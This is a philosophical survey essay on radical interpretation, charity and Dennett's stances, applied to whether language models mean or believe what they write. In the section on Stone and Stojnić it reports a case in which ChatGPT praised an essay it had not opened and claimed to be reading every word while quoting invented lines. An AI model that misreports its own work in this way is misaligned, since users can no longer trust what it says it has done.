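# Radical interpretation, charity and the attribution of beliefs to language models

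## How an interpreter works out beliefs and meanings together

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what a speaker means and believes without a dictionary, a translator or any prior knowledge of the speaker's mind. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) built a theory of language and thought around this task, beginning in the 1970s. In the same period another American philosopher, Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), developed a related account of belief that starts from predicting behaviour in general, including speech. Both held, roughly, that having beliefs means being something whose behaviour an interpreter can make sense of by assigning it beliefs, a view for which chatbots are now a hard case.

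Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Spain and it writes "Madrid is the capital of Spain". We can ask three separate questions: whether the sentence means anything, whether the chatbot means it, and whether the chatbot believes it. A parrot that squawks the sentence means nothing by it, though any English speaker can understand the words. A liar who tells a tourist that Lisbon is the capital of Spain means exactly that but does not believe it. So a reader can know what the chatbot's sentence means in English without knowing whether the chatbot means it or believes it.

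### The circle of belief and meaning

In Davidson's 1973 essay "Radical Interpretation", a speaker named Kurt says "Es regnet". An interpreter who knows no German could conclude that Kurt believed it was raining if she knew that his words meant this and that he was sincere. She could also work out what the words meant if she knew that he believed it was raining and was voicing that belief. But she knows neither what he means nor what he believes, so she has to produce theories of both at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* treats this as the basic problem of radical interpretation.

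Davidson adapted the set-up from his teacher W. V. Quine, who had imagined a linguist compiling a translation manual for an unknown language. Davidson's interpreter has to connect Kurt's words with the weather, and a translation manual would not be enough for that. Someone could learn from it that "Es regnet" translates "Il pleut" without understanding either sentence.

The difficulty remains even when both people seem to speak the same language. An article in The New York Review of Books gives the example of an old friend who remarks, in English, that the sea is calm today. The listener assumes that the friend's words mean what the listener would mean by them. This assumption is also an interpretation, though a great deal of evidence supports it.

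The interpreter breaks into the circle by starting with an attitude that Davidson called holding true. Kurt holds a sentence true when he takes it to be true, whatever it means, and Davidson supposed that an interpreter could detect this from Kurt's behaviour before she understood a word. Kirk Ludwig explains in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* that the attitude results from what Kurt believes together with what he takes the sentence to mean. If the interpreter can fix one of these, she can infer the other.

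### From observations to truth conditions

The interpreter starts by collecting cases. Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, when it is raining near him, but not on Sunday, when it is dry. Sentences like this help at this stage because whether he accepts them depends on what is happening around him. He holds the German for "two plus two is four" true in any weather, so his surroundings give no hint of what it means.

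With enough cases from Kurt and his neighbours, she generalises: speakers of this language hold "Es regnet" true when, and only when, it is raining near them. So far this is a claim about what people accept. To get from there to what the sentence means, she assumes that they are mostly right about the weather in front of them. If they accept the sentence when it is raining, and are mostly right, then rain is what makes it true. The result is a truth-condition sentence:

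> "Es regnet", as uttered by a speaker x of Kurt's language at a time t, is true if and only if it is raining near x at t.

Philosophers call such a sentence a T-sentence, after the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed in the 1930s how to define truth for formal languages. Tarski took translation for granted and used it to define truth. Davidson instead started from an understanding of truth and used it to work out what sentences mean. The T-sentence includes the variables x and t because "Es regnet" can be true in Hamburg at noon and false in Munich an hour later.

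A T-sentence can be true and still get the meaning wrong. Because snow is white and grass is green, it is true that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. Part of Davidson's reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* sets out, is that the interpreter needs a finite set of rules for words and for ways of combining them, and these rules must yield a T-sentence for everything Kurt could say. A rule that pairs "Schnee" with grass will also yield a T-sentence for "Das ist Schnee", which fails when Kurt says it while pointing at a snowdrift. The other part is that T-sentences must work as laws, holding even in circumstances that never arose. If snow had been another colour, "Schnee ist weiss" would have been false even if grass were still green.

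The interpreter then uses her first guesses about meaning to infer more of Kurt's beliefs. Some of these look odd, so she revises either the beliefs she has attributed to him or her guesses about meaning, and tests again. She stops when further changes no longer improve the fit.

When a remark does not fit her theory, an interpreter can revise either the belief she attributes to the speaker or the meaning she assigns to his words. Suppose Kurt looks at his window on a cloudless day and says "Es regnet". According to the T-sentence, he has said something false. He may have a false belief, perhaps because a neighbour's sprinkler is wetting the glass and he takes it for rain. Or the T-sentence may be wrong, and "regnet" covers any water that falls from above, in which case Kurt has said something true about the sprinkler. The utterance fits both explanations equally well, so the interpreter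 shows him the sprinkler. If he takes the remark back, she has reason to keep the meaning and attribute a false belief, and if he repeats it, she has reason to change the meaning. But this test also assumes, among other things, that he has seen the sprinkler and knows what sprinklers do, so her evidence bears only on the theory as a whole.

More than one theory may fit all the evidence. Davidson accepted this and compared it to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where different numbers describe the same temperatures.

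### The principle of charity

The assumption that Kurt is mostly right about the weather is an instance of the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must read a speaker as largely consistent and largely right about the world. Quine had used a milder version as a maxim for translators, who should suspect the translation when a foreigner's assertion looks startlingly false. Davidson strengthened the principle and later divided it into two parts, coherence and correspondence.

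Coherence concerns how a speaker's attitudes fit together. The interpreter assumes that Kurt reasons more or less logically and acts in ways that make sense given what he wants and thinks. In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) considers a person who sincerely makes two assertions that, as we understand them, contradict each other. The plainer the contradiction, the more reason we have to wonder whether we have understood the assertions, and we may also come to doubt what we took the words to mean. Having a belief also requires having other, related beliefs. In Ludwig's example, nobody would credit a woman with believing that there is a gun in the desk drawer unless she also believed that guns fire bullets and that drawers open and have space inside them.

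Psychologists have documented many cases of people reasoning badly. In one well-known experiment, students see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other. The right cards are E and 4, but many college students choose E and 5. Ludwig denies that such results refute charity, because the experimenter can identify the mistake only by assuming that the students understood the instructions, wanted to answer correctly and knew what a vowel was. Part of the mistake may also come from a difference in meaning. In conversation, "if" often suggests that a rule runs both ways, and a student who understood it that way would have good reason to turn over the 5. That reading doesn't explain why the same students leave the 4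 alone, which Ludwig suggests is due to inattention. As in the example of Kurt and the sprinkler, the interpreter attributes part of the odd behavior to meaning and part to error.

Correspondence concerns the link between beliefs and the world. Davidson thought an interpreter can do no better at the start than suppose that whatever causes a belief in the speaker would cause the same belief in her. If dogs prompt Kurt's belief, it is probably a belief about dogs. This starting policy allows exceptions. For example, someone who does not know that dogs bark may hear barking on a dark night without forming any belief about a dog. Davidson sometimes described the principle as a call to maximise agreement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this description misleading, because the interpreter should assign a false belief wherever the rest of what she knows about the speaker makes that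 more reasonable. Ludwig also thinks agreement is the wrong thing to stress. In his view, the interpreter breaks the circle by assuming that a speaker's beliefs about his surroundings are mostly true, which lets her work out what those beliefs are about.

Davidson thought that charity was compulsory because, without it, an interpreter could make any meaning fit any utterance by assuming a suitable false belief. If Kurt's beliefs about the weather might be anything at all, his saying "Es regnet" in the rain is no evidence that the words concern rain, because he might believe that it is snowing, or that it is Thursday. In the 1973 essay Davidson concluded that we have grounds for crediting a creature with beliefs or speech only if we can interpret its behaviour in a way that makes most of its beliefs fit together and, as far as we can judge, come out true.

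Charity, in Davidson's sense, is a requirement of method and does not call for kindness. In his 1986 essay "The Interpersonal Comparison of Values", Davidson warned against confusing it with the "moral, or moralistic, advice" to view other people's opinions with sympathy or look for generous readings of their motives. People can choose whether to follow that advice, and following it presupposes that they already understand what the other person believes and wants. For example, a reader who excuses a rude email because the sender had a bad day is being generous, but the reader first had to use charity in Davidson's sense to interpret the email and see that it was rude. An interpreter can use this kind of charity and still conclude that the sender is a liar or a brute.

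Davidson defended correspondence by arguing that language is public by nature, so anyone who has a language must be open to correct interpretation from public evidence. Ludwig accepts that language is for communication. He thinks this may show that speakers with mostly true beliefs and similar languages could come to understand one another, but not that any possible speaker, in any circumstances, is open to interpretation. He offers a more limited justification for everyday practice. We can make decent guesses about what other people are thinking because they share our psychology, our kind of body and our kind of surroundings. Ludwig's objection seems right, and it matters for non-human subjects because this more limited justification covers only creatures like us.

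### Dennett's three stances

Dennett approached belief through prediction. His 1971 paper "Intentional Systems" distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a system will do, using a chess-playing computer as the example.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts the machine's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. A physicist who knew the state of every circuit could in principle work out which move would appear on the screen, but nobody could finish the calculation before the game was over.

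The design stance ignores the physics and relies on how the system is designed to work. A programmer who knows that the program searches six moves ahead and counts the value of the pieces can predict that it will take a pawn even if doing so loses a rook on the eighth move. These predictions hold as long as the hardware works, but if a chip burns out, the programmer has to go back to the physics.

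Someone playing against the program usually knows nothing about its code. She takes the intentional stance, which means she treats the program as a rational agent that wants to win, knows the rules and can see the position, and predicts that it will do what such an agent would do. If she leaves her queen undefended, she expects to lose it. The prediction takes a second and is usually right. It will sometimes fail against the pawn-grabbing program, because a rational player would have seen the trap. In those cases, someone who knows the program's design can predict its move better. The intentional stance is just as useful for predicting people. Ludwig compares predicting where someone's body will be at noon tomorrow from its physical constitution with predicting it from the person's intention to keep a lunch appointment.

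Interpretationism, also called interpretivism, is the view that a system has beliefs if and only if its behaviour is well explained by assigning it beliefs. It rejects the suggestions that treating the program as a player who wants to win is only a useful fiction, and that Davidson's method only gathers evidence about beliefs that consist in something else, hidden inside the speaker. Davidson argued that we have no other concept of what beliefs are "really" like to compare with the beliefs a good interpreter assigns, so the interpreter's strategies are "nothing but the process of determining what is true about them". Davidson and Dennett set different standards for having beliefs. Davidson doubted that animals without speech, or a computer that merely answers typed questions, could have them, while Dennett attributed beliefs to much simpler systems because he thought having beliefs consists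 only in predictable patterns of behaviour.

### A language model as the subject

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. A program picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again, repeating these steps to build a whole answer. Developers usually train the model further to respond to questions and requests as an assistant would.

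Such a system is an unusual case for the radical interpreter. She did not know Kurt's language, but she could see that he was looking out of a window at the rain. The chatbot writes better English than most people, and its words seem to need no interpreting, but it learned that English from an enormous body of human writing, which may be the source of the order an interpreter finds in its output. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" agrees with the facts at least partly because the people who wrote about Spain had the facts right. The model's sentences are also largely consistent with one another, as were the ones it learned from. Davidson's method was designed for a speaker who responds to visible surroundings, and it does not settle in advance whether consistency and truth acquired from human writing count towards the model's having beliefs. Ludwig's more modest support does not help here either,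 because a language model shares neither our bodies nor our surroundings, and how far it shares our psychology is part of what the interpreter wants to find out.

The other oddity is that a model's answers depend on the prompt, the text that a user or developer supplies and that the model continues. A chatbot will write that the Earth is round if asked plainly, but the same model may argue fluently that it is flat if told to answer as a convinced flat-earther. People can play parts too, but an interpreter can also watch what an actor says and does offstage. A model produces nothing without some text to continue, and in commercial products that text often includes instructions from the developer that the user never sees. Davidson's interpreter began from the sentences that Kurt held true, but with a language model she first has to decide which of its outputs, if any, show what it holds true.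 She also has to decide whether what might have beliefs is the network itself or the assistant whose part it has learned to write.

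## Why a system that only exchanges text may mean nothing by it

People readily attribute beliefs to animals without language and to computers that answer typed questions. Davidson denied that such animals have beliefs, and he thought that typed answers could not show that a computer has any. His reasons differ in the two cases, and some of them do not apply to language models.

### Animals without language

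The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing the neighbour's cat towards an oak tree. The cat swerves and runs up a maple instead, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up at the oak. Malcolm thought that anyone watching could rightly say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. Davidson (1975) discussed the example in "Thought and Talk" and returned to it in "Rational Animals" (1982), where he asked what exactly the dog was supposed to believe.

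Suppose we say that a dog believes a cat climbed an oak, and the oak happens to be the oldest tree nearby. Nothing seems to settle whether the dog also believes that the cat climbed the oldest tree nearby. In a person these would be two beliefs, since someone could hold one without the other, and we could find out by asking. Davidson also doubted that the dog could think of the oak as a tree at all, because that would take many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water and can burn. He conceded that these points show only that there probably can't be much thought without language.

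Davidson conceded that we explain and predict what dogs do by assigning them beliefs, and that we have no practical alternative. But he denied that this success proves that dogs have beliefs. Someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better explanation of one than that it wants to destroy an airplane. Davidson thought this observer would be justified but wrong, because the desire belonged to the engineers who made the missile move as it does.

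His main argument concerns propositional attitudes, which are states such as belief, desire and intention that are directed at a proposition, as in believing that it is raining. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs it as follows:

1. A creature that has any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.
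4. So a creature that has any propositional attitudes has language.

Davidson used the example of surprise to argue that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief. In his example, he believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. A creature with no beliefs could be startled, but to be surprised about the coin he has to notice that his earlier belief was false, and this is a belief about a belief. Davidson thought nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to such surprises. A believer therefore needs the idea of error, and so the idea that things are a certain way whatever anyone believes. An animal can tell colours apart, learn where the food is and treat new cases like old ones without this idea.

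Davidson brought in language because it was the only way he could think of to acquire the idea of error. Two people who disagree about whether a coin is in a pocket must be thinking of the same coin, and must both understand that one of them is wrong. He admitted that he did not know how to show there was no other way, and offered an analogy instead. Someone bolted to the ground can tell which direction a distant tree is in but not how far away it is, whereas someone who can walk can take a second bearing and find where the lines cross. In what Davidson called triangulation, two creatures respond to the same object and to each other's responses, and language is the baseline between them. When a toddler calls a horse "cow" and her father says "no, horse", he gives her a standard of correctness that her own reactions could not supply.

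Davidson also used triangulation to try to settle what a thought is about, and Ludwig's *Triangulation Triangulated* separates the two uses. When the toddler says "cow" in front of a cow, the causes of her word include the cow, the light coming off it and the pattern on her retina. Her father also responds to the cow, but not to the pattern on her retina, and Davidson took the cause they share to be what her word is about.

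Research on young children challenges the argument. In the usual test of whether children understand false belief, a child watches someone put a toy in one place and leave, watches someone else move it, and then has to say where the first person will look for it. Most children pass at about four. But two- and three-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs. If children who fail the test lack the concept of belief, these children have beliefs without the concept. Some psychologists answered that the test demands too much language and self-control. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) designed a version without words, and their results suggest that children understand false belief before they can talk. If so, the concept does not depend on language. Roskies concludes that the argument fails either way, but grants that the infants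 may have only a forerunner of the concept.

Roskies also cites experiments on surprise. Wynn (1992) showed five-month-olds a toy, hid it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind the screen. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy. Davidson could have replied that they were only startled, because a longer look does not show that an infant compared an old belief with a new one. So the infant studies weaken his argument without refuting it. It seems to me harder to answer Roskies's objection that triangulation does not obviously require speech, since two creatures could also respond to an object and to each other by acting on it together.

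Couto (2022) reads Davidson as a sceptic who held only that we could never confirm that a creature without language thinks. Davidson's own wording in "Rational Animals" was stronger: "a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language".

A language model trained only on text has words for cats and trees, which the dog lacks, but unlike the dog it has never encountered either. A chatbot can write that "the cat went up the oak" and "the cat went up the oldest tree in sight" report different beliefs, and it can write pages of general truths about trees. If it means what it writes, Davidson's reasons for doubting that the dog has beliefs do not apply to it. But fluent sentences are evidence of belief only if the chatbot means something by them, a question Davidson took up in two essays on computers.

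### Davidson on computers

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson simplified the set-up so that the interrogator questions a single object and must decide whether it thinks. He did not object to machines as such. He wrote that if his best friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would change his mind about what materials a person might be made of and still regard his friend as a person.

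Suppose the object answers in good English and seems to know about the world. Davidson accepted that this could not be an accident and that thought must be responsible for the answers. But the thought may be that of a programmer who knows what dogs are, settled what the words stand for, and gave the machine only rules for connecting words with other words. The interrogator would then be right to take the answers as meaningful, though the machine would mean nothing by them. A typed conversation cannot rule this out, because the interrogator never sees how the words on the screen are connected with things in the world. Davidson therefore objected that the test "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed", whereas critics often complain that Turing relied too much on outward behaviour.

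A language model learns its connections between words in training, from text by people who knew about dogs, rather than having them written in by hand. Because it has learned something, it is less like a puppet than the machine Davidson imagined. His doubt still applies, because the model itself has no acquaintance with dogs.

Davidson then let the interrogator watch the machine at work. It has sensors, and when a dog is in range it answers "That's a dog". If a person did this, we could assume that she had learned the word through experience of dogs, but a machine may have come with a program that produces the sentence. To show why the difference matters, Davidson borrowed an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A man has learned the word "dog" from animals that look exactly like dogs but are really another kind, which we can call cogs. When he meets his first real dog he says "That's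 a dog", but he is mistaken, because his word applies to cogs. He is disposed to say the same things as we are, but he means something different because he learned the word from different animals. Davidson concluded that a computer that has never encountered a dog cannot mean dog by "dog", and that there is no reason to think it means anything at all.

Davidson took this demand for a history very far. In "Representation and Interpretation", also from 1990, he imagines lightning striking a rotten log in a swamp and by pure chance producing an exact physical copy of him. The copy seems to recognise his friends and to answer questions in English. He held that it would have no thoughts because it had never learned anything from the world, not because its origin was strange.

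The same essay gives the example of a computer that lists Alitalia Flight 19 from Turin to London, which departs at 8:30 on Tuesday mornings. A traveller can learn the time from the computer, but Davidson denied that the computer knows it, because it does not know what flights are, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. As with the gun in the desk drawer, having one belief requires having others, a view philosophers call holism. Davidson said the same about chess computers, which Dennett was willing to describe as wanting to win. To want to win at chess, a player needs a general idea of winning, and ordinary desires compete with other desires and fade when they are repeatedly frustrated.

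Davidson allowed that someone could add the missing information about flights and Turin, and in principle everything else, but the computers he knew in 1990 were far from having all of it. A current language model can explain what a flight is, say where Turin is and work out which day follows Monday, so if its sentences express beliefs at all, a belief about Flight 19 would be one of many related beliefs. Holism about beliefs is therefore a weak reason for doubting today's models. Holism about desires may be a better one, but the main obstacle is the demand for a history.

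Davidson saw no reason in principle why an artefact could not think. But he held that it would need to resemble a person physically in important ways, so that an interpreter could see what it was responding to, and to have learned from dealing with the world. He also thought it made sense to treat thinking as a matter of degree, as it surely is in a developing child.

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts that a machine without the right causal links cannot think about Socrates or water, but denies that it therefore cannot think. Kuczynski argues that a brain kept alive in a vat could not think about Socrates either, but could still dream and do mathematics. It could also grasp what a leg is, because that only requires knowing what legs do. Without the causal links it would lack some concepts, but it would be no less intelligent. The example relies on our existing belief that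 a human brain thinks, whereas whether a computer thinks is the question at issue. But Kuczynski has found a real gap in Davidson's reasoning, since a computer's inability to mean dog by "dog" does not imply that it means nothing by "seven" or "if".

Montminy argues in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem* that Davidson's reasons for requiring triangulation show at most that a thinker must be able to take part in it, not that it must already have done so. Someone who accepts this could credit the swamp copy with thoughts as soon as it left the swamp, provided it could respond to things together with other people.

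### The octopus test

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, reached a conclusion close to Davidson's by way of a definition. They call any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, its form. Meaning is a relation between forms and what speakers use them to do:

> M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains each pair (e, i) in which e can be used to evoke i. "Open the window!" is paired with the intent to get someone to open a window. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. Listeners do this using the expression's conventional meaning, which stays constant across uses, and what they know about the situation. In one of the paper's examples, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", and the listener has to work out that this means putting a hand inside the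 coat. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only to predict strings of text is given expressions without intents, and so has too little information to learn the relation between them.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in reply to similar messages. A may well be satisfied, because she supplies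 the meaning herself. In the terms of the previous section, she is interpreting charitably, so she does not notice that there is nobody to interpret. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller say the octopus has no idea what she means and cannot help.

The story contains a claim about meaning and a prediction that a system trained only on form will fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" The prediction has not held up well for chatbots. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think that chatbots' outputs are meaningless, take it as beyond question that chatbots write fluent and informative text. The octopus, however, had overheard only two people's messages, while a language model has processed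 an enormous amount of text that includes advice about bears. Bender and Koller were also discussing systems trained only to predict text, whereas developers now train chatbots further on people's ratings of their answers.

The claim about meaning does not depend on the prediction, since someone could hold that an octopus that gave A excellent advice would still mean nothing by it. But the octopus's failure to help with the bear was supposed to show what it lacked. Without that failure, the argument rests on the premise that nobody can work out what speakers intend from the text they produce.

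Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, dispute this premise. They point out that cats cause people to write about cats, and that this text causes the states inside a model that have to do with cats, so cats are an indirect cause of those states. They add that a sign need not be caused by what it represents. A barometer represents a coming storm, for example, because a drop in air pressure causes both the storm and the reading.

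Davidson had anticipated the appeal to long causal chains. He granted that knowledge of dogs must have played some role in the history of a computer that says "That's a dog", but replied that this may not justify thinking that the computer knows anything about dogs. Elsewhere he was less strict, requiring only that a thought about squid or sawdust "somehow traces back causally to appropriate samples". A language model meets that condition, but it does not clearly meet his further condition that a thinker must itself have learned from dealing with the world. People also learn some words entirely from text, but they already know other words that they learned by encountering things. A model trained only on text is more like someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, a comparison that Bender and Koller take from Stevan Harnad.

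Goldstein and Levinstein also reply that a capable enough reader could form hypotheses about what produced the text. Scientists infer microscopic things from what they can observe, and an octopus with an underwater copy of Wikipedia might likewise infer what sort of world and authors would produce such articles. They admit that direct evidence of models doing this is limited, but they cite Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained models on sequences generated by a hidden process and found that the models' internal states came to mirror its structure. This shows that a system can recover more than surface patterns from form alone, but not that it recovers what the patterns are about, since different subject matter can share a structure. Goldstein and Levinstein have no strong view on whether the octopus can represent the catapult.

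### Outputs without intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models lack those intentions. They go further than Davidson, who thought that a machine's answers could be meaningful even if the machine meant nothing by them.

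Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Most people judge that what she said was false, even though her listeners would take her to mean the baseball bat. So her intention helps to fix what "bat" means here. A speaker's intention also helps to fix what pronouns refer to. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman.

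Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a speaker's intentions matter to the meaning of all sentences, not only ambiguous ones, because any string of sounds or letters could belong to many possible languages, and the speaker's intentions settle which conventions apply. If someone says "There is something in the boot", her intention partly determines whether she is speaking British English, in which a boot can be part of a car, or Canadian English, in which it is footwear. These intentions need not be conscious. It is enough that Sita's thought about a flying mammal explains why she says "bat".

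They deny that a language model has even this much. Before the model processes any text, a program cuts the text into short pieces called tokens and gives each a number, and "bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat is meant. Training rewards the model for predicting tokens, so if it has any intentions, they are about tokens. When Sita gives someone directions to New York University, she relies on her memory of the subway, but they say the model has only stored information about which tokens go together.

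The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks because, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the number is only the starting point. At each later stage the model updates its representation of a word using the words before it, so "bat" can have one representation after a sentence about caves and another after a sentence about baseball. This difference can affect what the model writes next, which is close to the role that Hattiangadi and Schoubye give to Sita's thought. They would answer that the representations are still about tokens, not animals, so the dispute returns to what connects a model's states with the world.

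Davidson would also have objected to their method. He argued that understanding a machine's program may not reveal what the machine thinks, or even whether it thinks, because the designer's concepts and the concepts of belief and intention belong to different schemes of explanation. On his view, an interpreter assigns intentions along with beliefs and meanings, using what the machine does in its surroundings, so a description of how a model processes tokens cannot by itself show that the model has no intentions.

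Some philosophers hold that a model could borrow the meanings of its words from the community whose text it learned from, just as people use "Aristotle" to refer to a man they never met. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing also requires an intention to keep the word's existing reference. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not borrowed the name's reference.

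### Systems that see and act

Many current systems do more than exchange text. Goldstein and Levinstein note that some models process images and words together, so that a picture of a cat and the word "cat" have positions in the same internal space. An argument that language models mean nothing by their words because they only receive text would therefore apply, even if it succeeded, only to text-only models.

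Language models can also steer robots, at least simulated ones. An interpreter of such a model has much of what Davidson found lacking in Turing's test. She can move an object and see whether the model's next words and the robot's next movements change to match, much as the interpreter in the previous section showed Kurt the sprinkler. The objects in a simulation are not real, but the same check would work with a real robot.

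The demand for a history of contact with things is harder to meet. If a model could write about cups before it first steered a robot towards one, it did not learn the word by handling cups, and success at the task does not change how it learned the word. Photographs of cups in its training data connect it to cups more directly than sentences do, but people took those photographs and chose what to show.

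Models that use tools are a more promising case. Bender and Koller allow that communicative intents can be about computer file systems as well as the physical world. A model that works as a programming agent opens, changes and deletes files, and when it reports that a file is missing, an interpreter can check the same directory. If its developers also trained it on such tasks, it learned something about files by working with them. By Davidson's standard, such a model has a better claim to mean something by "file" than by "dog".

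## The case for attributing meanings and beliefs to language models

The arguments against attribution all take human speakers as the standard. Davidson required a thinker to have learned its words by interacting with the world, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye require a speaker to have the right intentions. Some defenders of attribution reply that words can have meanings without such a speaker. Others argue that a language model's behaviour gives us enough reason to treat it as having beliefs.

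### Meaning without a human speaker

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024, first published in 2021), Cappelen and Dever describe a bank that refuses Lucie a loan because a program called SmartCredit has classed her as high risk. Lucie wants to know why. Any explanation must first establish what makes the program's output a verdict about Lucie, or about risk. SmartCredit is a neural network that turns numbers into other numbers, and an engineer could follow every step of the calculation without learning what makes the output about her or about risk.

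Cappelen and Dever look for the answer in externalism, the view that what words and thoughts are about depends partly on history and surroundings, not only on what is inside the speaker. Putnam's man who learned "dog" from cogs illustrates this view. They think existing externalist theories are modelled too closely on human psychology, so they keep the central idea and abstract away from the details specific to humans.

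One of the theories they adapt comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Parents name a baby Aristotle, other people pick up the name from them, and each new speaker intends to refer to whoever the previous speaker referred to. SmartCredit named nobody and intends nothing, so Kripke's theory does not apply to it as it stands. But the program's training may fix what its labels mean, much as the naming fixes whom "Aristotle" refers to. Suppose the bank trained SmartCredit on records in which staff had marked past borrowers who failed to repay as "high risk". The records tie the label to failure to repay, so when the program gives Lucie the label, the output means that she is unlikely to repay. It means this even if the network relies mostly on postcodes, in which case the output may well be false. If the staff had instead given the label to borrowers who paid late, it would mean something else.

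This still leaves choices open, because the designers, the staff who marked the records and the bank may each have understood "high risk" differently. Cappelen and Dever choose between accounts of what fixes the content by adapting Timothy Williamson's principle of charity. Williamson's interpreter tries to attribute as much knowledge as possible to the speaker, whereas Davidson's tries to attribute mostly true beliefs. Cappelen and Dever instead favour the account that would give the most knowledge to the people reading the output. Their version of charity does not require the system to believe or know anything.

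Mścisławski (2022) objects in his review of the book, *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?*, that Cappelen and Dever never say what they mean by "content" and do not sufficiently justify moving to another theory when one runs into trouble. Lederman and Mahowald raise a more damaging objection in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They imagine a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and whose croak sounds like the English word "rain". People could learn about the next day's weather from the frog, but it would not have said anything about rain. A principle based only on what readers can learn seems to imply that the frog did say something about rain.

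Unlike the frog, SmartCredit produced its output partly because people use the words "high risk". Lederman and Mahowald base their account of meaning on this kind of connection. If a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the copies still refers to the poet, because the copies come from something an author wrote. If the wind happens to shape the same name in sand, the name refers to nobody. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a language model's sentences can inherit meaning too, even when nobody has written them before. A model trained on intelligible text writes intelligible text, but would write gibberish if it were trained on gibberish. Through this link, its sentences inherit the way words combine as well as what each word means. A program that drew single words at random from a library might produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but only luck would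 have put the words together, so the sentence as a whole would mean nothing.

Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that the right theory of human language already covers chatbots. On their view, if Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, answers a question with "Madrid is the capital of Spain", it has produced an ordinary, true English sentence. They call meaning "a low bar" and think that meaning depends on social conventions and the mechanisms that produce language, not on a mind or an intention. Even people sometimes say something other than what they have in mind. A passenger who mixes up left and right and says "turn left" has still told the driver to turn left.

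Stone and Stojnić's main example is a conversation with ChatGPT that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in 2025. She had asked it to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It called one of them "a stunning piece" without having opened the link. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied that it was reading every word, and quoted lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić argue that we can call these answers false or invented only if they mean what they appear to mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that we are judging what the sentences would have meant if a person had written them. They could also ask what determines which of its two senses "bat" has, if no intention does. The surrounding conversation can settle some such cases, as when ChatGPT wrote "those pieces" and the words referred to Guinzburg's essays.

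Stone and Stojnić do not try to show that Claude itself means that Madrid is the capital of Spain, let alone believes it. The most direct argument for attributing beliefs comes from Dennett.

### Dennett's real patterns

In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett argued that a believer is simply any system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. He imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. A Martian and a human watch a woman answer the telephone, ask her husband whether he is bringing the boss home to dinner, and tell him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, after an enormous calculation. But Dennett thought the Martian would be missing something real, because it would not see why the prediction would still hold if the husband took another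 route or went to a different wine shop.

Dennett explained what he meant by "real" ten years later, in "Real Patterns". Suppose a picture of 900 dots shows black squares alternating with white ones, and we flip some of the dots at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, we can instead send the short rule for the squares and a list of the nine positions, which takes 90 bits at ten bits per position. If we flip each dot with a probability of one half, the squares disappear and there is almost certainly no way to shorten the message. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list. Beliefs and desires shorten the description of behaviour in the same way. "She wants coffee and thinks the café is open" replaces a long list of movements, and it can describe a real pattern even if she sometimes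 walks past without going in.

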